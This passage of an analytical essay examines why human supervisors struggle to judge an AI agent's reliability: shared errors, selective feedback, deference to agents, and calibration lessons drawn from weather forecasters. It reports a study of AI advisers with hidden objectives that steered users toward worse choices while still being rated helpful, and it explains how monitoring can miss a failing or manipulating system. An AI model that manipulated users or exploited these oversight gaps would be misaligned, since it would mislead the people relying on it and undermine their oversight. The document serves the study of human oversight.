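A supervisor who knows $h$ can work backwards from agreement to the agent's accuracy:

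$$a = \frac{A + h - 1}{2h - 1}$$

The table compares two cases, each with 1,000 claims, in which the agent is right on 98% and the supervisor on 95%. In the first, their errors are independent. In the second, the supervisor makes the same mistake on 18 of the 20 claims the agent gets wrong, perhaps because both follow a manual that misstates a rule.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
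| Both right | 931 | 948 |
| Only the agent wrong | 19 | 2 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 49 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 18 |
| Agreement | 93.2% | 96.6% |

When errors are independent, agreement is excellent evidence that a given claim is correct, since only one of the 932 claims on which the two agree is wrong. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the agent is right in 49 of the 68 disputes. A supervisor who blames the agent for every dispute will estimate its error rate at 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2% that the formula gives.

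But the formula only works if the supervisor knows their own accuracy, and when errors are rare, a small mistake about it can change the estimate a lot. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time but believes it is 95%, agreement falls to 88.4% and the formula gives an agent error rate of 7.3%. At $h = 0.5$ the supervisor is guessing, and agreement carries no information. Lu and Yin recommend having people decide historical cases with known answers so they learn how accurate they are.

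When the agent and supervisor share errors, the agent is no better than before but agrees with the supervisor more often. The supervisor now notices only 2 of the agent's 20 mistakes. The formula gives an accuracy of 101.8%, an impossible figure that signals the errors aren't independent, but a milder overlap would produce a figure that looks plausible.

An agent and its supervisor can come to share errors in many ways. An agent that learned from a department's past decisions will also have learned the department's habitual mistakes, and a forged invoice can fool both the agent and the supervisor. The most common cause may be that the supervisor reads the agent's decision before making up their own mind.

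### The errors that come to light on their own

Supervisors learn some outcomes without anyone checking, because claimants complain. Suppose that 5% of the month's 200 wrong settlements draw a complaint and nobody finds out about the rest. The supervisor then hears of 10 errors in 10,000 claims. This visible error rate of 0.1% is a twentieth of the true rate and far below the 1.5% at which a check pays for itself. A supervisor who believes the visible rate will let every settlement through unchecked, at a cost of 80,000 dollars a month.

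More data makes this worse. The supervisor from the previous section started with an estimated error rate of 5%, held as firmly as if it rested on 20 cases. If that supervisor counts every claim without a complaint as correct, the ideal learning rule gives an estimate of 11/10,020, or 0.11%, after one month. The supervisor will be as confident in this estimate as if someone had checked ten thousand claims.

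The visible error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that supervisors learn about. Dividing a visible rate of 0.1% by a share of 5% gives the true rate of 2%, but supervisors rarely know the share. If the share were 2%, the same ten complaints would mean that 5% of claims were wrong.

Trends in complaints can also mislead, because some kinds of error draw more complaints than others. Suppose half of the 200 errors are underpayments, a tenth of which lead to a complaint, and the other half are overpayments, which nobody complains about. The supervisor still receives the same ten complaints. If a new version of the agent makes 50 underpayments and 200 overpayments, complaints fall to five while errors rise to 250. A supervisor relying on complaints will think the error rate has halved when it has risen by a quarter.

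Complaints also depend on people realising that something went wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be the best. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they made the odds of participants preferring it roughly five to eight times higher. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral adviser. The ratings are somewhat informative, since the neutral adviser's were higher, but a company that saw only the 76% to 87% would have little reason to suspect a problem.

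Several fields have studied learning from outcomes that people see selectively. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome, as with a refused loan. In Lu and Yin's example, a college can count the students it wrongly admitted but not those it wrongly rejected. If it uses a model that rejects more applicants, its visible errors may fall even though it is turning away more good students.

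A related problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors use the definitive test mainly on patients whose first test was positive, so the cases the first test missed stay hidden. The same thing happens when a supervisor checks only the claims that the agent marks as doubtful. Suppose 40 of the 500 claims it marks are wrong, as are 160 of the 9,500 it leaves unmarked. The supervisor finds 40 errors and may conclude that the agent marks every error, when it marks only a fifth of them. The error rate among the unmarked claims is about 1.7%, just high enough to make checking them worthwhile. To discover this, the supervisor would need the true answers for at least some unmarked claims, which the records don't contain.

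The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is prompt and accurate and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. The vessel experiments were kind because participants saw the correct answers immediately. In a wicked environment, experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and their own decisions may contribute to this. A supervisor who thinks motor claims are safe won't check them, so won't find their errors. The physicians who gave the invented drug mostly to "high sensitivity" patients produced misleading evidence in much the same way.

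### Physicians with a failing AI

Experiments on medical diagnosis give reason to doubt that a supervisor who sees no outcomes would notice a badly failing AI through increased disagreement with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinicians, describes a 2023 mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

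That experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It was a simulated reading exercise with the tools of its time, and Sánchez treats such evidence as a source of hypotheses. Results from actual screening have been much better. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. An AI can improve results overall and still mislead its users in the cases it gets wrong. The older experiment doesn't establish whether people would notice if those cases became common.

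Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 48 participants in Germany in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call all the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, 40% were junior doctors working under supervision, and 23% were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

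The researchers had in fact set the advice by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, to signal that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the advice before they answered. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, a technique called cognitive forcing that should keep people thinking for themselves.

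Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people, going by the answers the second group gave before seeing the advice. After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants (six people) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

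Committing to an answer before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, people who did this were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. They were also no more likely to notice the decline (8 of 24 did when asked, compared with 10 of 24 in the advice-first group).

This second group's record of disagreements with the AI should have shown them that it was unreliable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time unaided and makes errors independently of the AI. By the formula above, they would disagree on about 3 of the first 10 recordings, 4 of the next 10, then 5, then 8. If the AI really were 96% accurate, they would disagree on about 2 in 10, and 8 disagreements would occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000 sets of 10.

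Yet in any single disagreement, this physician has good reason to defer. If the AI is 96% accurate and the physician 80%, the AI will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. A person who settles disagreements one at a time can therefore defer every time without asking why there are so many. The number of disagreements is the evidence about the AI's error rate, but nothing in the experiment prompted people to count them.

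The confidence ratings fit this explanation. People in the group that judged first became less confident in their initial answers over the session, although those answers did not get worse. Across both groups, trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% led people to question their own judgement before questioning the AI, but they call this interpretation exploratory.

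Participants almost certainly received no outcome feedback. The published procedure goes from the recording to the classification and the ratings, with no step that reveals the true diagnosis, although the paper doesn't say that participants never saw it. If they didn't, the experiment shows how hard it is to notice a failing AI without outcomes, but not whether physicians would miss the same decline if they learned the diagnoses later.

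Schlicker and colleagues list other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The mismatched displays appeared only in the last block, when the AI was always wrong, so the two effects can't be separated. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without the patient or any other clinical information. Real malfunctions would probably be subtler, since few hospital systems go from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases. Real physicians also have less time, though more information about the patient might help them. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions with tools that track many cases at once, since a physician treating one patient at a time is unlikely to see a trend. Sánchez describes a deployed sepsis prediction model whose AUC was only 0.63 when independent researchers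 tested it. Nobody had noticed the decline in its calibration through routine use.

### When an agent's choices have no right answer

On longer tasks, AI agents also make many choices that reasonable experts would make differently, and a supervisor can't mark these right or wrong even in principle, as they could a judgment that a heart sound is normal or abnormal. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of how professionals handle such choices. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of something, each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

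*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by output. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which side the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side.

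*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that on the four analytical decisions, analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. The agent's side on the final recommendation, which was set by a coin flip, had a smaller effect of 17 points that was not statistically clear. But the earlier choices largely determined the recommendation. The agent's sides on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

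When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Supervisors may therefore answer sincerely but wrongly when an organisation asks how much they rely on an AI.

Many of the analysts probably had not formed a view before the agent gave its own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

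These results show deference rather than error, because both options were defensible and an analyst who followed the agent every time made no mistake by doing so. The work was also better with the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who is new to a subject and has an hour to finish may be right to accept a competent colleague's suggestions.

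It is a mistake for an organisation to treat the analyst's approval as independent evidence that the agent's work is good. These analysts approved whichever side the coin had chosen, so their approval contained little information about the choice. Asking several analysts would not help much either. KIberblick reports that, without an assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so ten analysts who each work with it may agree because they all took the same advice.

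The 86% figure may not carry over to other work. The agent had instructions to take a side, the analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and the trial used only one task, with synthetic data. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence on things that matter to them.

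### How approval habits form

Outside the laboratory, developers have the longest experience of supervising agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The developers restricted in advance what an agent could do, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the finished code.

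These developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests are often a good substitute for knowing whether code is correct, because a program that fails one has a definite fault. But passing them proves only that the code does what the tests cover, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research on agent-written fixes that passed their tests and still didn't work. If the agent also wrote the tests, a misunderstanding in the code may well be in the tests too. This is another case of shared errors, and it would leave the developer with a long record of apparent successes.

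Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as do the authors, so the findings may partly reflect one company's habits. Interviews at one point in time also don't show whether people approve more as they gain experience.

The evidence on whether expertise protects people is mixed. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, and they completed less as a result. IT之家 reports that in the analysts' trial, neither research experience nor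 self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two results are compatible because expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution but gives them less reason to resist a defensible option.

Oversight probably wears down over a long deployment even if the supervisor starts out careful, partly because there is so much work to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which moved their attention from single outputs to summaries of many. That may well be an improvement, but it means a person's impression of an agent depends more and more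 on what the tools were built to show.

When people check less, they find fewer errors, which can make the AI seem to have improved. Suppose the insurer's supervisor reads 1,000 claims a month and catches 90% of the errors in them, finding 18. Other duties then cut this to 250 hurried checks that catch only 45% of the errors, so the supervisor finds two or three a month. Anyone judging by the number of errors found will think the agent has become far more reliable.

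Dividing by the number of checks helps only partly. It gives a rate of 1.8% at first and 0.9% later, although the true rate has stayed at 2%. If a check still costs 6 dollars, checks this poor now cost more than they save, so the supervisor would be right to stop them. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agent no longer needs checking, because the insurer would still gain by paying for careful checks.

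Supervisors may also lose the skill their judgement depends on. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who used AI routinely during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Together with the surveys and interviews, the study makes the argument plausible, but none of this research followed the same supervisors for months and measured what they believed. If supervisors' skill declines, their agreement with the AI becomes weaker evidence that it is right, just as they come to rely on that agreement more. A supervisor who assumes they are as accurate as before will also be too quick to blame the AI when they disagree with it.

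## How weather forecasters became well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people whose stated probabilities match events. Their working conditions are almost the opposite of a claims supervisor's: they write down the chance of rain, and within a day or two a gauge shows whether it rained. That suggests an argument for treating supervisors of AI the same way:

1. Weather forecasters are well calibrated.
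2. Regular feedback made them so.
3. Supervisors of AI can get the same feedback.

Forecasters are well calibrated about rain, with some exceptions. The evidence that feedback caused this is weaker, and a claims supervisor can get comparable feedback only if the insurer pays for it.

### Forecasts that a gauge can check

The Travelers Weather Service began publishing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The National Weather Service tried them in Los Angeles and San Francisco over the next two years and extended them nationwide in 1965. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) gives the official definition of the forecast event as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a point in the forecast area. In practice, the service measures this at one official rain gauge. Each forecast also covers a fixed period, such as tonight or tomorrow.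 With the threshold, gauge and period all set in advance, nobody can argue afterwards about whether a light drizzle counted.

Even so, only 40% of forecasters in a 1972 survey preferred the official definition, while 36% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. A forecaster who means the chance of rain somewhere in the city will state a higher number than one who means the chance of rain in the gauge, and will look badly calibrated even if both understand the weather equally well.

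The service can score its forecasts because they are numbers and the outcomes are on record. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) cites a 1967 memorandum on using one region's verification printout to improve rain probabilities. Meteorologists usually compare a score with a baseline that requires no forecasting ability, such as giving the normal frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

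### Splitting the Brier score

Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is $q$ and states $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$.

To split the score into parts, meteorologists group the forecasts by stated probability. Suppose group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, and rain followed a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them, while the share across all $n$ forecasts was $\bar{o}$. Then

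$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability here means calibration, and lower values are better. Resolution is high when rain is much more common in some groups than in others, which requires discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rained, so the forecaster cannot affect it.

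Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 50 days and an 80% chance on another 50. It rains on 15 days in the first group and 35 in the second, or 30% and 70% of the time. Both forecasts were off by 10 percentage points, so the reliability term is 0.1², or 0.01. It rained on half of all the days, and each group's rate differs from that by 20 points, so the resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

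Forecasting 50% every day would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster beat the baseline by 12%. Forecasting 30% and 70% would have removed the reliability term and scored 0.21. The forecaster could then have improved further only by telling wet days from dry ones more accurately. Some of the 0.01 may be due to chance, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made these 100 forecasts would get a reliability term of about 0.003 on average.

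The same split distinguishes the two claims supervisors who rank complex and routine claims equally well. Both have a resolution of 0.0009. The supervisor who states the true error rates, 11% for complex claims and 1% for routine ones, has a reliability term of zero and a total score of 0.0187. The one who states 30% and 10% has a reliability term of 0.0109 and a total score of 0.0296.

### How good the forecasters were

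The claim that forecasters are well calibrated owes much to the meteorologist Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler of Indiana University's business school. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that forecasters can reliably state probabilities for precipitation and temperature. They later reviewed the evidence for an audience of statisticians in *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984).

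Murphy and Winkler's field experiments in the early 1970s had more mixed results. In Denver, two forecasters gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973). Two other forecasters in the same office instead gave probabilities for ranges with a fixed width of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit. These probabilities were considerably too high, according to *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). With only two people using each method, the difference could be due to the individual forecasters, but it may also mean that calibration depends on how the question is asked.

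### What they did with automated guidance

Another of these experiments resembles supervising an AI. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle had access to automated rain probabilities from PEATMOS, a system that combined a physical model of the atmosphere with statistics on how often rain had followed similar output from the model. From December 1972 to March 1973, the forecasters first studied all their other information and wrote down a probability of rain. Then they looked at the PEATMOS figure and wrote down a final probability.

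On average, forecasters moved about a fifth of the way towards the figure they saw, and their scores barely changed. At that rate, a forecaster who had said 30% and then saw 50% would have moved to 34%.

In Seattle, the forecasters were probably right to move their forecasts so little toward the PEATMOS guidance. It rained in 28% of the forecast periods there, while the PEATMOS forecasts averaged 43% and the forecasters' own averaged 35%. When PEATMOS gave a 100% chance of rain, it rained 12 times out of 21. In Great Falls, PEATMOS was better calibrated than the forecasters, so moving further toward it might have helped. The average move was nearly the same in both offices, 18% of the way to the PEATMOS forecast in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle, which suggests the forecasters weren't adjusting much to how good the guidance was in their own region. They might have moved further if they had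 seen the guidance before forming a view from everything else.

The final probabilities in Great Falls were mostly too high:

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 398 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 952 | 2% |
| 20% | 526 | 10% |
| 30% | 271 | 23% |
| 40% | 149 | 25% |
| 50% | 172 | 49% |
| 60% | 110 | 41% |

The average forecast chance of rain was 20%, but it rained 12% of the time. When the forecasters said 20%, it rained half that often. The data cover only one winter, and a single storm could count many times because the forecasts covered five cities and three periods each. But the forecasters were experienced, and the national programme had begun more than seven years earlier.

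### Whether feedback was the cause

The most direct test was an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. Murphy and Harald Daan compared its first and second years in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (1984) and found that calibration feedback helped. However, the forecasters also had an extra year of experience by the second year, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of feedback from that of experience.

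Indirect evidence comes from St. Louis, where 14 forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts in the same winter as the Great Falls experiment. Each set gave the chance of rain at particular gauges and the chance of rain at at least one of 20 gauges across the metropolitan area. Winkler and Murphy found that the forecasts for particular gauges were quite reliable, but those for the whole area were far too low.

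Rain somewhere in an area is at least as likely as rain at any one point in it, and usually more likely. Yet *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that in 89% of cases the forecasters' probability for the area only equaled the highest they gave any of five individual points, and in 8% it was lower. The service normally checks one gauge, so these forecasters had little chance to learn how often it rains somewhere in the area. They also had less practice with the question, and some may have misunderstood it. Still, the same people forecasting the same weather were well calibrated only on the kind of event the service normally scored.

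The Denver result is harder to explain by feedback alone. The service published temperature forecasts without probabilities, so its forecasters had no routine record of how often a 50% range contained the actual temperature. But the four Denver forecasters averaged 26 years of experience and had seen thousands of their own temperature forecasts miss by a few degrees. Long practice at forecasts whose outcomes are soon known may be enough for good calibration, even if nobody calculates a score.

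Good automated guidance is another possible cause. Murphy compared automated and human forecasts in the United States and found that the humans were generally better at 12 to 24 hours ahead and about equal at 36 to 48. Over the preceding decade, the automated forecasts had improved at least as much as the human ones, which relied partly on them. Better guidance could therefore account for some of the later improvement in human forecasts. But it can't explain much of what happened in Great Falls and Seattle, where forecasters' scores were almost the same before and after they saw the guidance.

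Forecasters also know how often it normally rains in their city at each time of year. A forecaster who simply stated that frequency every day would be well calibrated in the long run. A supervisor with a new AI agent has no such figure to start from.

Some forecasts stay biased despite feedback. The National Hurricane Center, part of the weather service, estimates the probability that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that from 2023 to 2025 the two-day probabilities were fairly well calibrated in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The seven-day probabilities, which the center has issued since 2023, were too low over most of their range, even though the center checks them every year.

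That feedback contains less information than it would if each forecast covered a different disturbance. Forecasters made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, but many were six-hourly updates on the same disturbance, and only 13 tropical storms formed all season.

Forecasters may also have reasons to state probabilities they don't believe. Joslyn (2007) cites evidence that they overstate probabilities when safety is at stake. About half of the 689 forecasters who answered the 1972 survey were affected by how they thought the public would read their numbers. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the normal frequency of rain. A supervisor whose employer punishes missed errors has a similar reason to overstate the AI's error rate, and better feedback won't remove it.

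Feedback probably helped forecasters, but they also had long practice, known base rates and improving guidance. An organisation that copies only the scoring should expect a smaller effect. The evidence on short calibration training courses is separate.

### The same feedback in a claims office

Some of the forecasters' conditions already hold in the insurer's example, and others would be easy to arrange. The agent settles 10,000 claims a month, so there are plenty of cases, and the insurer has a baseline, which is to give every claim a 2% chance of error. The insurer could ask the supervisor to write down a probability of error before checking a claim. It could also define an error, for instance as a settlement more than 50 dollars away from what an experienced adjuster would pay.

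The biggest difference is that the insurer has no equivalent of a rain gauge, which is easy to read and records rain whatever the forecast was. In Great Falls it rained on 2 of the 398 occasions when the forecasters had put the chance at zero, and the record includes both misses. A supervisor who checks only doubtful claims has no such record for the ones that seemed safe. To get one, the insurer has to check a random sample of all claims, whatever the supervisor thinks of them.

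Errors are also much rarer than rain. That winter, the average Great Falls forecaster made 294 forecasts, and rain followed about 35 of them. To see 35 errors at a 2% error rate, a claims supervisor would need the outcomes of 1,750 claims, which would cost 10,500 dollars. Miscalibration is also harder to spot when events are rare. If a forecaster says 20% when the true chance of rain is 10%, only about 10 days in 100 will be wet instead of 20, which is hard to miss. A supervisor who estimates a 1% error rate when the true rate is 2% will see about two errors in 100 claims instead of one, and that could easily be chance. Yet the mistake matters, because checking is worth its cost once the error rate reaches 1.5%.

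The insurer may also replace the agent with a new version, whereas the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. A forecaster can compare their own view with guidance from several independent models, but the supervisor's nearest equivalent is often the agent's own stated confidence, which comes from the system being supervised.

### Hurricane forecasters as supervisors of AI

In 2025, hurricane forecasters began supervising AI models too. Every six hours during a storm, the National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of the storm's position and maximum wind up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many models and decide how far to follow each. After the season, the center compares the official forecast and the models with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. It includes only the occasions when all of them made a forecast, so skipping hard cases can't improve a model's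 score.

Forecast errors depend partly on how hard the storms are to predict. In 2025 the official two-day forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms were off by 13.7 knots on average, up from 10.0 over the previous five seasons. The error of a simple baseline, which uses only a storm's recent behaviour and historical averages, also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots. Relative to that baseline, the forecasters improved slightly, from 39% better to 41% better. Similarly, an insurer whose AI agent's error rate rises after a flood could run a simple fixed rule on the same claims each month to see whether the claims have become harder.

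The center also uses past errors, rather than a forecaster's feeling, to show how uncertain a track is. It draws the forecast cone from circles sized to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors of the previous five years. For 2026, the circle for two-day Atlantic forecasts has a radius of 62 nautical miles, 5 less than the year before. An insurer could likewise give supervisors the AI's error rate from past audits instead of leaving them to judge it by feel.

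The 2025 season was the first in which the center used AI-based models in real-time operations. Wallace Hogsett, its science and operations officer, describes the process in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The center and its partners tested the models before using any of them for operational decisions, and forecasters then brought them in as guidance as they gained experience. Cangialosi and colleagues report these average errors for the official forecast and Google DeepMind's model:

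| 2025 season | Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position (nautical miles) | Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| | DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position (nautical miles) | Official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| | DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind (knots) | Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
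| | DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind (knots) | Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| | DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind was mostly better than the official forecast at predicting where storms would go. On wind speed, it was about as good in the Atlantic and clearly worse in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific. Another AI model, from the European weather centre, was excellent on position but had basically no skill on wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted AI models in general would have relied on some poor wind speed forecasts.

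Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That doesn't fit the 2025 position errors, although it may fit a longer record in which DeepMind's model barely appears.

The forecasters seem to have partly followed the scores. In both oceans, the errors in their official two-day and three-day position forecasts were smaller than those of the center's established methods for combining models, but larger than DeepMind's. One would expect this if the forecasters moved towards the AI model's forecast without fully adopting it, though they may have beaten the older methods for other reasons.

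The gap remained after a full season of published results. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, showing that DeepMind's position errors up to 6 September 2026 were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a quiet Atlantic season and a busy Pacific one, so the comparison probably depends heavily on Pacific storms.

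The remaining gap doesn't prove that forecasters trust the model too little, because the center deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. Officials planning an evacuation can't easily use a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest position errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around at first. The official forecast shifted steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. To test whether consistency explains the gap, researchers could smooth DeepMind's forecasts until they were as steady as the official ones and then compare the errors. If the smoothed forecasts were still more accurate, forecasters would be losing accuracy for some other reason.

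These comparisons measure only how much forecasters rely on the AI, and they do so indirectly. To learn whether forecasters are calibrated about the AI, the center would have to ask them before each storm how large they expect the AI's error to be.

Forecasters would also need to update their beliefs as new versions of the model came out. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction for its AI model's tendency to underestimate storm strength. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the model's wind errors to a third of their previous size. So far it applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the sets of forecasts that professionals mostly use. A forecaster who learned in 2025 to ignore the model on wind speed would now be partly out of date.

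## Whether calibration can be trained

Weather forecasters learned calibration on the job, where they could compare every forecast with the result. Few organisations can give an AI's supervisor such feedback, but most could provide a short course before the AI goes live. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide from a consultancy that applies behavioural research, says that "calibration is trainable". That is true of people judging their own answers, although the gains are often only a few percentage points. There is much less reason to think that the same training makes people better at judging an AI.

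### What people learn from a calibration graph

The best-known attempt is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), in which people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions. According to Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000), trainees answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and stated how likely they were to be right. After each session, they received a calibration graph, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed these with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

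In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, training improved calibration considerably, but almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. They saw the same pattern when they cut the training to three sessions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related kinds of probability judgement and not at all to two others.

The speed suggests that trainees learned to adjust their numbers. They never found out which of their answers were right, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) mention in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, so the feedback can't have taught them any geography or history. But one graph can show someone that they are right 70% of the time when they say 80%, and from then on they can say 70%. This corrects the numbers without changing which answers the person doubts most, so the AUC stays the same. A claims supervisor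 who gives complex claims a 30% chance of error and routine ones 10% could learn from one good graph to say 11% and 1%. A supervisor who gives every claim 2% would learn nothing useful, because 2% already matches the overall error rate.

The second of these papers is a follow-up with 500 new judgements, such as which of two cities has more people. Fifteen of the trainees took part three to twelve months after their training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared them with 12 untrained people and eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including themselves.

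| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal: 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group was the best calibrated, which is encouraging after so long. But participants weren't randomly assigned to groups, and a third of the original trainees didn't return.

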